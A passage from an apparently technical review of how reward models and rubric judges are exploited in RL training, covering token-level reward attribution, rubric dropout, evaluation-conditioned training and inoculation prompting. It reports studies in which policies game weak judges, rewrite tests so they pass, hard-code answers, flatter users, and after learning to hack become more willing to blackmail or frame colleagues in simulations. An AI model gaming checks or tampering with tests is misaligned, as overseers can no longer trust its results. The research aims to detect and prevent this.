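Even so, their method helped. During training, it treats each of several sampled answers as a hypothesis and gives less weight to those whose predicted rewards don't match the observed ones. Three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained with it did better on several mathematics benchmarks than the same models trained with GRPO, while using up to 50% fewer tokens. In mathematics, a model can get evidence about which answer is correct from its own work, for instance by substituting a solution back into an equation, but this isn't evidence about whether its grader is reliable.

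Conversations and tools can provide feedback. If a user replies that a palindrome poem was clever but unreadable, the policy learns something about the reward and can write the next poem differently. The position paper includes cases like this, where an agent improves from informative observations without receiving a reward. A language model already has the memory this requires, because the conversation is part of its input. Training would have to add a reason to ask, try and revise, and rewarding a single answer gives the model little reason to do so.

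The feedback also has to come from the right source. In the robot and game benchmarks, the reward the policy observes after deployment is the one that determines its final score, so adapting to it always helps. A coding agent that can run tests observes only a proxy for what the user needs. If the tests miss something, the agent can use the results to pass them sooner without learning anything about what they missed. Similarly, a policy that could see its scores for several goldfish poems in a row might find out that it was writing for the judge who overrates rhyme, and its scores would then rise while the poems got worse.

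## Experiments that expose which tokens or criteria earned the reward

A developer can often find out what earned a score as well as how reliable it is. If a reward model produced the score, attribution methods can estimate how much each word or sentence contributed. If the score came from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, a judge assessed each criterion and a formula combined the results. Researchers have given training algorithms both the estimated contributions and the per-criterion results, and some have also shown the criteria to the policy.

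### Dividing one score among tokens

A policy writes a poem one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished poem. In PPO, the update for each token depends on how the reward from that point on compares with a second network's prediction of it. If a poem scores 1.8 and the whole reward arrives at the end, a good opening line and a clumsy closing line are both followed by 1.8, and the algorithm needs many poems to learn which line was better. Dividing the score among the tokens places some of the reward at the ones that earned it.

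An early method divided the reward among tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the model's internal summary of the text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights in the last layer, rescaled them to sum to one over the answer, and gave each token that share of the score. This adds almost no computation because the reward model already calculates the weights. The table compares the method's average reward during training with that of ordinary PPO and of an equal split among all tokens.

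| Task | Policy | Whole score at the end | Equal split | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, the attention method reached ordinary PPO's best average reward in fewer than half the steps. On dialogue, however, the equal split achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain without any information about which tokens mattered, so much of the benefit there came from rewards arriving earlier. When Chan and colleagues made the policy write longer reviews, ordinary PPO often became unstable, while every method that spread out the reward stayed stable.

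Attention weights are never negative, so a bad line in a good poem still earns a positive share. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values instead, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The members here are segments of the answer. For a set of segments S, let v(S) be the reward model's score when all the other segments are blank. With N segments in total, segment i receives

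$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in score when segment i joins, if the segments join one at a time in random order.

Suppose a goldfish poem has three lines. A and B rhyme, and C is clumsy. A blank page scores 0, A or B alone scores 0.4, and the two together score 2.0. Adding C always lowers the score by 0.2, so the whole poem scores 1.8. Across all the orders in which the lines can be added, A comes before B half the time and adds 0.4. The other half of the time, it completes the rhyme and adds 1.6. A's average contribution is therefore 1.0, B's is also 1.0, and C's is −0.2. These sum to 1.8, the score of the whole poem.

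Twenty segments have more than a million subsets, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose cost grows only with the square of the number of segments. They also group tokens into phrases or sentences. On a summarization task, a thousand training steps took 48 GPU-hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases, for similar rewards. They trained policies with PPO on film reviews, summaries and instructions, and averaged the final test rewards over five runs:

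| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal split | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The equal split did worse than ordinary PPO on instruction following, although Chan and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar policy and reward model. Small differences between these methods may therefore depend on the training settings. The Shapley calculation also requires the reward model to score texts with parts missing, although it was trained on complete answers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward models can't score such texts meaningfully.

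A faster approach appears in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), last updated in October 2026. It estimates how much the score would change if a padding token, which carries little meaning, replaced token i:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here E is the list of token embeddings, e_i is the embedding of token i, and e_∅ is the embedding of the padding token. The gradient shows how the score responds to small changes in each embedding. Computing the estimates for all tokens takes one forward and one backward pass through the reward model, whereas replacing the tokens would take a separate pass for each.

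Wu and colleagues apply this to a process reward model, which scores every step of a mathematical solution. If a step scores R_s, each of its tokens receives

$$R_s\Big(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\Big)$$

with η = 0.5. GRPO normally uses only whether the final answer is correct, and the researchers add these token rewards to that signal. For a policy of 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with ordinary GRPO, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% with the full method. So a little over half of the gain came from dividing the reward within steps. In another comparison, on mathematics and programming, the method averaged 40.7%, against 33.5% for GRPO and 36.0% and 38.4% for two other kinds of token reward. A smaller policy reached GRPO's best accuracy on one benchmark in a third to a quarter of the steps.

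The gains depend on the choice of process reward model and token. Accuracy was 50.0% with the weakest of three process reward models, and 50.3% with the best one when an end-of-turn marker replaced the padding token. Both are slightly below the 50.6% that the best model's step scores achieved without division.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Adding rewards along the way can change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of addition that is safe. Let Φ be any function of the state s, and give the policy an extra reward of

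$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever action a takes it from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping, and the theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

For text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and γ is usually 1. Each intermediate value of Φ is then added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards for a whole poem add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the prompt. If Φ is zero for every finished poem, all poems written for a given prompt gain the same constant and their ranking doesn't change.

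Chan and colleagues claim that their method meets this condition, with Φ equal to the final score times the attention on the tokens so far. But this Φ isn't a function of only the text so far. Two poems with the same opening line may end with scores of 1.8 and 0.1, which would give that line two different potentials. This Φ also isn't zero for finished poems.

Their conclusion still holds for a simpler reason: each poem's shares add up to its score. In the version they mostly use, shares that add up to the same amount replace part or all of the final score, so no poem's total changes. Their basic version adds the shares to the original score, which doubles every total. This does not change the ranking, but it halves the relative strength of any KL penalty.

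Cao and colleagues also invoke the theorem, but their proof instead shows that total rewards are equal. Shapley values sum to the full score, so with γ = 1 every policy has the same expected reward as before. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converts attributions into positive shares that sum to one, so the totals are equal and the optimal policy is again unchanged. However, the conversion removes negative values, so the clumsy line C in the three-line poem would go from −0.2 to about +0.24.

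The token rewards of Wu and colleagues satisfy neither condition. The rewards for a step with n tokens sum to (n + η) times the step's score, so a longer step with the same positive score receives more total reward. The best policy may therefore change. That could be an improvement if the process reward model correctly identifies sound steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Where the guarantee holds, it preserves the optimal policy under the proxy reward, even if that reward is mistaken. If the reward model overrates rhyme, the optimal policy still rhymes too much after the score is divided. Accurate attribution could even teach the policy to overuse rhyme sooner, because the rhyming words would receive the largest rewards. Attribution identifies what the reward model responded to, but it doesn't show whether that response was right.

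### Whether answers improve with the score

Chan and colleagues warn that a method that optimizes the reward better could also worsen overoptimization. They saw no sign of this but did not explore it fully. In their experiments and in those of Cao and colleagues, attribution led to a higher reward at a given KL distance from the starting policy. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine improvement, but these comparisons use the proxy reward, and exploiting the proxy more efficiently would produce the same result.

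Independent judges offer better evidence. They preferred answers from Chan and colleagues' dialogue policy to answers from ordinary PPO 69% of the time. For Cao and colleagues' policies, the figures were 61% for summaries and 56% for instructions. These comparisons are encouraging, but they cover only finished policies, so they can't show whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

Koo and colleagues report both the reward model's score and a win rate, so readers can see where the two diverge. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of partly masked texts. In the "tuned" rows, an automatic search weighted the attributions to maximize the reward model's score on validation data.

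| How the score is divided | Helpfulness data: score | Helpfulness data: win rate | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and attention, tuned | 6.47 | 56.9% | 4.48 | 51.1% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |

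The results are mixed on whether SHAP leads to overoptimization. On UltraFeedback, SHAP raised the score and lowered the win rate, as overoptimization would. The tuned combination of SHAP and attention had the second-highest score of all the methods tested and the lowest win rate. But on the helpfulness data, SHAP left the score almost unchanged and raised the win rate. The UltraFeedback policy trained with SHAP also had the best MT-Bench result, 7.81, compared with 7.17 for the policy trained with the undivided score.

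Wu and colleagues measured accuracy against known answers, the closest thing to a gold reward in mathematics, and their method was more accurate than GRPO throughout the training run they plotted. But their policy was also trained on whether its final answers were correct, so the experiment didn't test attribution with a badly flawed reward. None of the four studies tracked a gold score while training a policy on attributions from a reward model with known errors.

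### Errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

With a rubric, the breakdown comes before the score. A rubric for the goldfish poem might give a weight of 3 to being optimistic, 2 to being about a goldfish and 1 to rhyming. A language model acting as judge decides whether the poem meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. A gloomy rhyming poem about a goldfish gets 3/6, or 0.5. The judge's three decisions exist, but the training algorithm normally receives only the 0.5.

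A policy can exploit this reward by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one in others. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a reference panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

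To detect the judge's errors, the researchers measured the share of criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted part of a compound requirement, gave credit for content the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

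*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately biases the judge's reward by adding half a point whenever an answer shows a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and tracks the score without this bonus. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Before training on medical questions, one policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Training raised its score to 47.4 without the added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

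A stronger judge doesn't fill gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent. The researchers call this imbalance a plausible cause but note that their evidence is only correlational.

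The formula that combines the criteria can also be at fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy whose score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while its score on separate physician criteria for whether an answer was appropriate fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed diagnosis by meeting many easy criteria. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the change caused by a paraphrase.

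The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. With this remedy, the appropriateness score at the end of training was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on the detailed criteria also rose, to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them or adding failure conditions recovered a third of the loss in appropriateness. The remedy is partial, since the policy was still far less appropriate than before training. It doesn't require giving the training algorithm more information, because the judge can apply the groups before sending one number.

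### Withholding criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, published in August, make a smaller change. At each training step, their method removes a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here m_k is 1 if criterion k is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The method scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly, and it draws a new selection the next time the prompt comes up. The judge still assesses every criterion in one call, so the selection adds no compute. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The policy's input never includes the criteria.

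The economic argument for hiding a measure relied on people who dislike risk, and GRPO has no such aversion. Dropout has to work differently. Let u_i be the weighted sum of answer i's leads over its group's average on each criterion, and δ_{k,i} its lead on criterion k. If each criterion independently stays with probability 1 − f, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

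where ũ_i is the lead after dropout. Suppose two answers both lead by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, the average lead is 0.5 for both, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. An exploit that satisfies only one criterion therefore gets a noisier signal than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established mechanism. GRPO also rescales each group's rewards after dropout, which the formulas leave out.

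The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much, scored answers to prompts from outside the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score serves as the gold reward. Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

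| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: about 30% | Medicine: about 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: about 30% | Science: about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most clearly on science with the largest policy, where it raised the share of criteria the stronger judge passed at step 600 from 46.0% to 53.4%. GPT-4o-mini passed almost the same share with dropout (88.3%) as without it (89.5%), so more of the credit it gave was deserved. Without dropout, late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit.

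Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In the science runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the best gold score at any point was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria withheld, so a developer who stopped each run at its best point would gain about 2 points from dropout. Ordinary training stopped at its best point would also score much higher than dropout run to step 600. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop, which takes a stronger judge or some substitute for one.

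The medical results are less certain. At 1.7 billion parameters, withholding half the criteria produced no gain. At 4 billion, one run scored 26.2, 3 points above the single run without dropout, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly below it. None of the medical gains is larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs. The large science gains are about twice that difference, but each comes from a single run.

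Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, so a policy may still earn credit for a behaviour after dropout removes one copy. If two criteria are duplicates and f is 0.5, independent dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which removes both half the time. Its late gold scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent dropout. But the 2.8 comes from the second pair of medical runs at 4 billion parameters, and in the first pair independent dropout was ahead by 1.1.

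POW3R gives the training algorithm more detail. It examines the judge's decisions for all the answers to a prompt and gives more weight to the criteria on which those answers differ most, since these best separate good answers from bad. In Yang and colleagues' medical test with the 8-billion-parameter policy, POW3R's late gold score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights and no dropout, and it scored lower at every checkpoint they compared. This is possibly because answers differ most on the criteria the policy is just learning to exploit, and POW3R then increases the weight of those criteria.

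This is weak evidence against sending more detail to the algorithm. It comes from one run on one task, and the difference is again smaller than the difference between repeated runs. The run also used a simplified version of POW3R, without its smoothing over time or its balancing between categories of criteria.

### Showing the rubric to the policy

In all these rubric experiments, the criteria affected training only through the reward. RuscaRL (Zhou et al., 2025) also uses the rubric to help the policy explore, by guiding it as it generates training answers. If a policy almost never mentions when to call an ambulance, the training algorithm has hardly any examples of this to reward. With a criterion for this as guidance, the policy can produce such answers more often, and training can reinforce them.

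*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses RuscaRL as a baseline and tests every policy without the rubric. At 4 billion parameters, RuscaRL and ordinary rubric training both scored 31.9 on the detailed HealthBench criteria and averaged 45.2 and 45.6, respectively, over seven benchmarks. Appropriateness fell by the same amount with both methods. Guidance from the rubric changes which answers the policy tries, but the same weighted sum still determines which ones training reinforces.

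In self-distillation, another of the comparison methods, a copy of the model that can read the rubric guides the training of the policy, which can't. The trained policy averaged 36.6, less than the untrained model's 39.2, though self-distillation had a smaller budget for generating answers than the other methods. Neither method tells the policy about the judge's weaknesses, so these results don't show how the policy would use a label describing them.

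Mahmoud and colleagues used the rubric to measure how far the policy's ordinary behaviour is from its behaviour when it can read the criteria. At each checkpoint, they let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap is the difference in average log-probability per token. In all four main training runs, it shrank when the reference panel's score rose and grew when the score fell, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in absolute value. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score, including in the runs with the weak judge, whose own score kept rising almost to the end.

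A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop without running a stronger judge. The gap wouldn't reveal what the rubric leaves out, though, because the panel in this comparison used the same criteria.

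## Training policies with labels that describe the evaluator

A policy that can read its rubric still has no information about how well the judge applies it. Researchers have tried two ways of adding related information to the training prompt. In evaluation-conditioned training, the prompt describes the evaluator, including its flaws. In inoculation prompting, the prompt requests or permits the behaviour that the flawed feedback rewards. Both methods depend on changing the prompt after training.

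### Naming weak judges in training and a better one afterwards

Telling a policy who will judge its answer can make the answer worse, as in the earlier example with two judges, where the policy wrote easy rhymes in its goldfish poem whenever its input named the rhyme lover. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept this problem during training in order to avoid it after deployment. Each training prompt includes an evaluator label, which is text describing who or what will judge the answer. After deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

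The method targets systematic errors. Suppose half the training judges overrate rhyme so much that rhyming poems score higher on average. Without labels, the policy learns to rhyme every time. With labels, it scores higher by rhyming only for the judges who overrate rhyme, so it learns to adapt its poems to the judge. The developer hopes the policy will also write good poems when the label describes a judge with no flaws.

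Harris and colleagues connect the idea to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model may have learned what is true but report what a human judge would believe from limited evidence. Using a label that describes an ideal judge is a way to ask the model for the truth instead.

### Two small experiments

The political experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the flawed feedback consisted of example answers instead of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers to political prompts from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Positions that matched the viewpoint's politics got strong answers, and opposing positions got weak ones. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 6,300 of these answers. They trained one version without labels, one with labels that correctly described each answer's viewpoint, and one with the same labels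 shuffled.

For the test, the label described an unbiased evaluator, which no training prompt had done. The models answered 1,350 pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of an issue, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were even-handed.

The arithmetic experiment used PPO on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, right half the time, and the policy has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

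$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is wrong and the policy rejects it} \\ s & \text{if the answer is wrong and the policy accepts it} \\ \max(1, s) & \text{if the answer is right and the policy accepts it} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is right and the policy rejects it} \end{cases}$$

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label was s as a percentage of 1.5, so it ranged from 33% to 100%. In the test, the label was 0%. The table shows averages over five training runs for politics and nine for arithmetic.

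| Training | Even-handed pairs | False-positive rate on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Training without labels made the model less even-handed on politics, and correct labels recovered a little under half of that loss. The untrained model, given the same unbiased label, was still much more even-handed, so a developer would have no reason to train on such answers unless they also taught something useful. However, the untrained model refused in 8.7% of its answers, compared with 0.5% for the model trained with correct labels. Harris and colleagues treat the political results as showing only the direction of the effect, because closely related Claude models wrote the training answers and judged the test.

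In arithmetic, three of the nine runs with correct labels kept the original model's tendency to agree. If their false-positive rates stayed near 47%, the other six runs averaged about 9%. The false-positive rate seems to be a share of all answers, since the untrained model's rate and accuracy add up to exactly 100%. If so, the untrained model accepted about 95% of the wrong sums.

### What the controls rule out

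The results with shuffled labels show that the gain depends on the label matching the feedback, not on extra text in the prompt or a mention of monitoring.

But the control doesn't show that the policy treats the label as information about an evaluator. The unbiased label describes an evaluator who presents all political perspectives "with equal intellectual rigor", and the policy could treat that as an instruction. Training with correct labels would then teach it to follow the instruction, while training with shuffled labels would teach it to ignore it. Harris and colleagues did not test the same content phrased as a plain instruction, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

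The test labels also required less extrapolation than they appear to. An unbiased evaluator lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the political experiment tests interpolation. In arithmetic, rejecting a wrong sum gets more reward than accepting it whenever s is below 1, which was true of half the training prompts. At 0%, the policy only had to keep doing what already got the most reward at every label below 67%. Harris and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to keep using a label of 17%, which was withheld from training, so the results depended partly on a test outside the training range.

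The feedback wasn't consistently biased in one direction in either experiment. Averaged over s, accepting and rejecting a wrong sum both earned a reward of 1, so a policy without labels had no reason to change its habit. In the politics experiment, a model that can't see the viewpoint has to guess whether to write a strong or a weak answer. If both are equally common, two such guesses match half the time, which may be why the models without useful labels scored close to 50%. The experiments therefore show that labels can help a policy learn from evaluators whose flaws differ. They don't test the harder case, in which every evaluator overrates rhyme to a similar degree.

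Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that developers may describe their evaluators inaccurately, and the policy may learn from the inaccuracy. Harris and colleagues reply that it is easier to describe the flaws in feedback than to give feedback without them. The second is that a policy may disregard a label naming an evaluator that could not plausibly exist, and use labels only to recall what it has learned about real evaluators. They expect policies to take hypothetical evaluators seriously to some extent, but they are unsure.

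### Asking for the flaw

Inoculation prompting does not require a range of evaluators. For example, if the only available training poems rhyme too much, the developer adds "Rhyme as much as you can, even if the poem suffers" to every training prompt and removes the sentence after training. The hypothesis is that because the instruction already accounts for the rhymes, training does less to make the model rhyme when nobody asks.

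Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning in four settings:

- A Qwen model learned from programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. The inoculation prompt asked for code that would work only on that test.
- A Llama model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which only reviews that mentioned ambiance were positive. The prompt told it to rate such reviews higher.
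- A Gemma model learned mathematics from conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The prompt stated that the user's solution was correct.
- A Qwen model learned to write persuasive replies from online arguments that were also toxic. The prompt asked for a mean reply.

With a suitable prompt, the unwanted behaviour became less common in all four settings, and the models kept most of the skill the data were meant to teach. Every training solution in the programming experiment was a hack, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It presumably still learned syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks.

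The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the effect. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour. This measure predicted a prompt's success with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, no prompt brought out the behaviour, so the method gave no guidance.

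In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. A general prompt and one that mentioned insecure code both prevented this, but an irrelevant prompt and a placebo worded almost like the insecure-code prompt did not.

### Use in production and in reinforcement learning

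According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, the company used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6, along with tools that help researchers find mismatches between prompts and rewards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes inoculation prompting as "a backup mitigation" for misaligned generalization, secondary to checking the training environments and monitoring the training data. Neither document shows how much inoculation prompting helped on its own.

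The February document also describes a side effect of inoculation prompts. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power or pursue broad goals in the world. The highest scores went to mathematics problems with these prompts, though no environment scored above 18.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own training examples, so a prompt that asks for a hack will produce more hacks, and the training algorithm will reward them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in a task where the true reward is easy to calculate. The policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It submits one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can solve the problem or rewrite the test to accept anything. The proxy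 reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic is right.

Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96% of problems. When they used inoculation, the training prompt described how to override the test, and the policy cheated nearly every time during training but almost never after they removed the description. The same happened with another Qwen model.

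However, inoculation hurt the policy's arithmetic. The true reward fell early in training and recovered only partly, perhaps because cheating already earned full reward, so the policy had little more to gain by improving at the real task. Two alternatives preserved the true reward better. One lowered the reward whenever the policy tampered with a file, which a simple file comparison can detect. The other removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, which kept cheating near zero and produced the highest true reward, about 0.78. Correcting the reward or the data therefore seems better than permitting cheating when a developer can easily detect it.

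Khalifa and colleagues also tried telling the policy during training not to tamper with the test. This reduced both cheating and honest performance. The stricter of the two warnings they tried reduced the true reward to zero.

### Partial protection

Other experiments with reinforcement learning found weaker protection. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested policies on coding tasks under four different system prompts. Policies trained with inoculation hacked 23% to 45% of the time, with large differences between runs. An ordinary policy tested with its training prompt hacked 49.8% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared inoculation with methods that detect hacks and act on them. Inoculation gave partial protection, while the best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment that could not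 be hacked.

Inoculation can also be used more modestly, to keep hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems with faulty tests until it hacked almost every time. Without inoculation, the model became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. A prompt stating that hacking was acceptable in this case kept such misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to hack. But Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it covered.

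Jose and Stastny then tested whether a model could learn the same permission in advance, without a label in the prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had seen no such documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. It was also quicker to learn to hack.

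Their explanation is that the model already associated hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents had to override this association but may have strengthened it instead. Documents that taught a new association, between hacking and specific ethical views, did steer what the model learned later. So even if a policy consistently states a belief about its evaluator, that belief may not affect it the way the same statement in the prompt would.

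### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

A user who types the inoculation prompt may bring back the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on data that could lead them to identify as Hitler, and inoculated them with a prompt to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. With no prompt, none of the resulting models identified as Hitler. With the training prompt, they identified as Hitler in 90% of answers, and slight paraphrases of the prompt also brought the behaviour back.

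*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, November 2026) replaces the English prompt with a newly trained token that users cannot type, then deletes the token before deployment. On tasks such as dangerous sports advice, typing the English prompt made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after a standard form of inoculation, but at most 8% after inoculation with the token. The misaligned behaviour returns when the researchers restore the token, so the method hides the behaviour without removing it. The method also failed to prevent harassment and false agreement with users.

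Part of inoculation's effect may not depend on the prompt's content. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to show everything it was taught only after that sentence. Removing the sentence then suppresses both the bad behaviour and the useful skill. Africa and Holmes cite evidence that this explains some of the published results. It can't explain all of them, because irrelevant prompts worked much less well in Wichers and colleagues' experiments, and the placebo failed in Tan and colleagues'. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompting for the unwanted trait also reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and the strongest such prompt lowered it from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

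Reducing an unwanted behaviour doesn't by itself produce a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a test in which models had to correct a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Placing the inoculation prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with the wrong answer by 20.9 percentage points on average. But the models mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. They properly corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time in every condition.

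### Who has to know about the flaw

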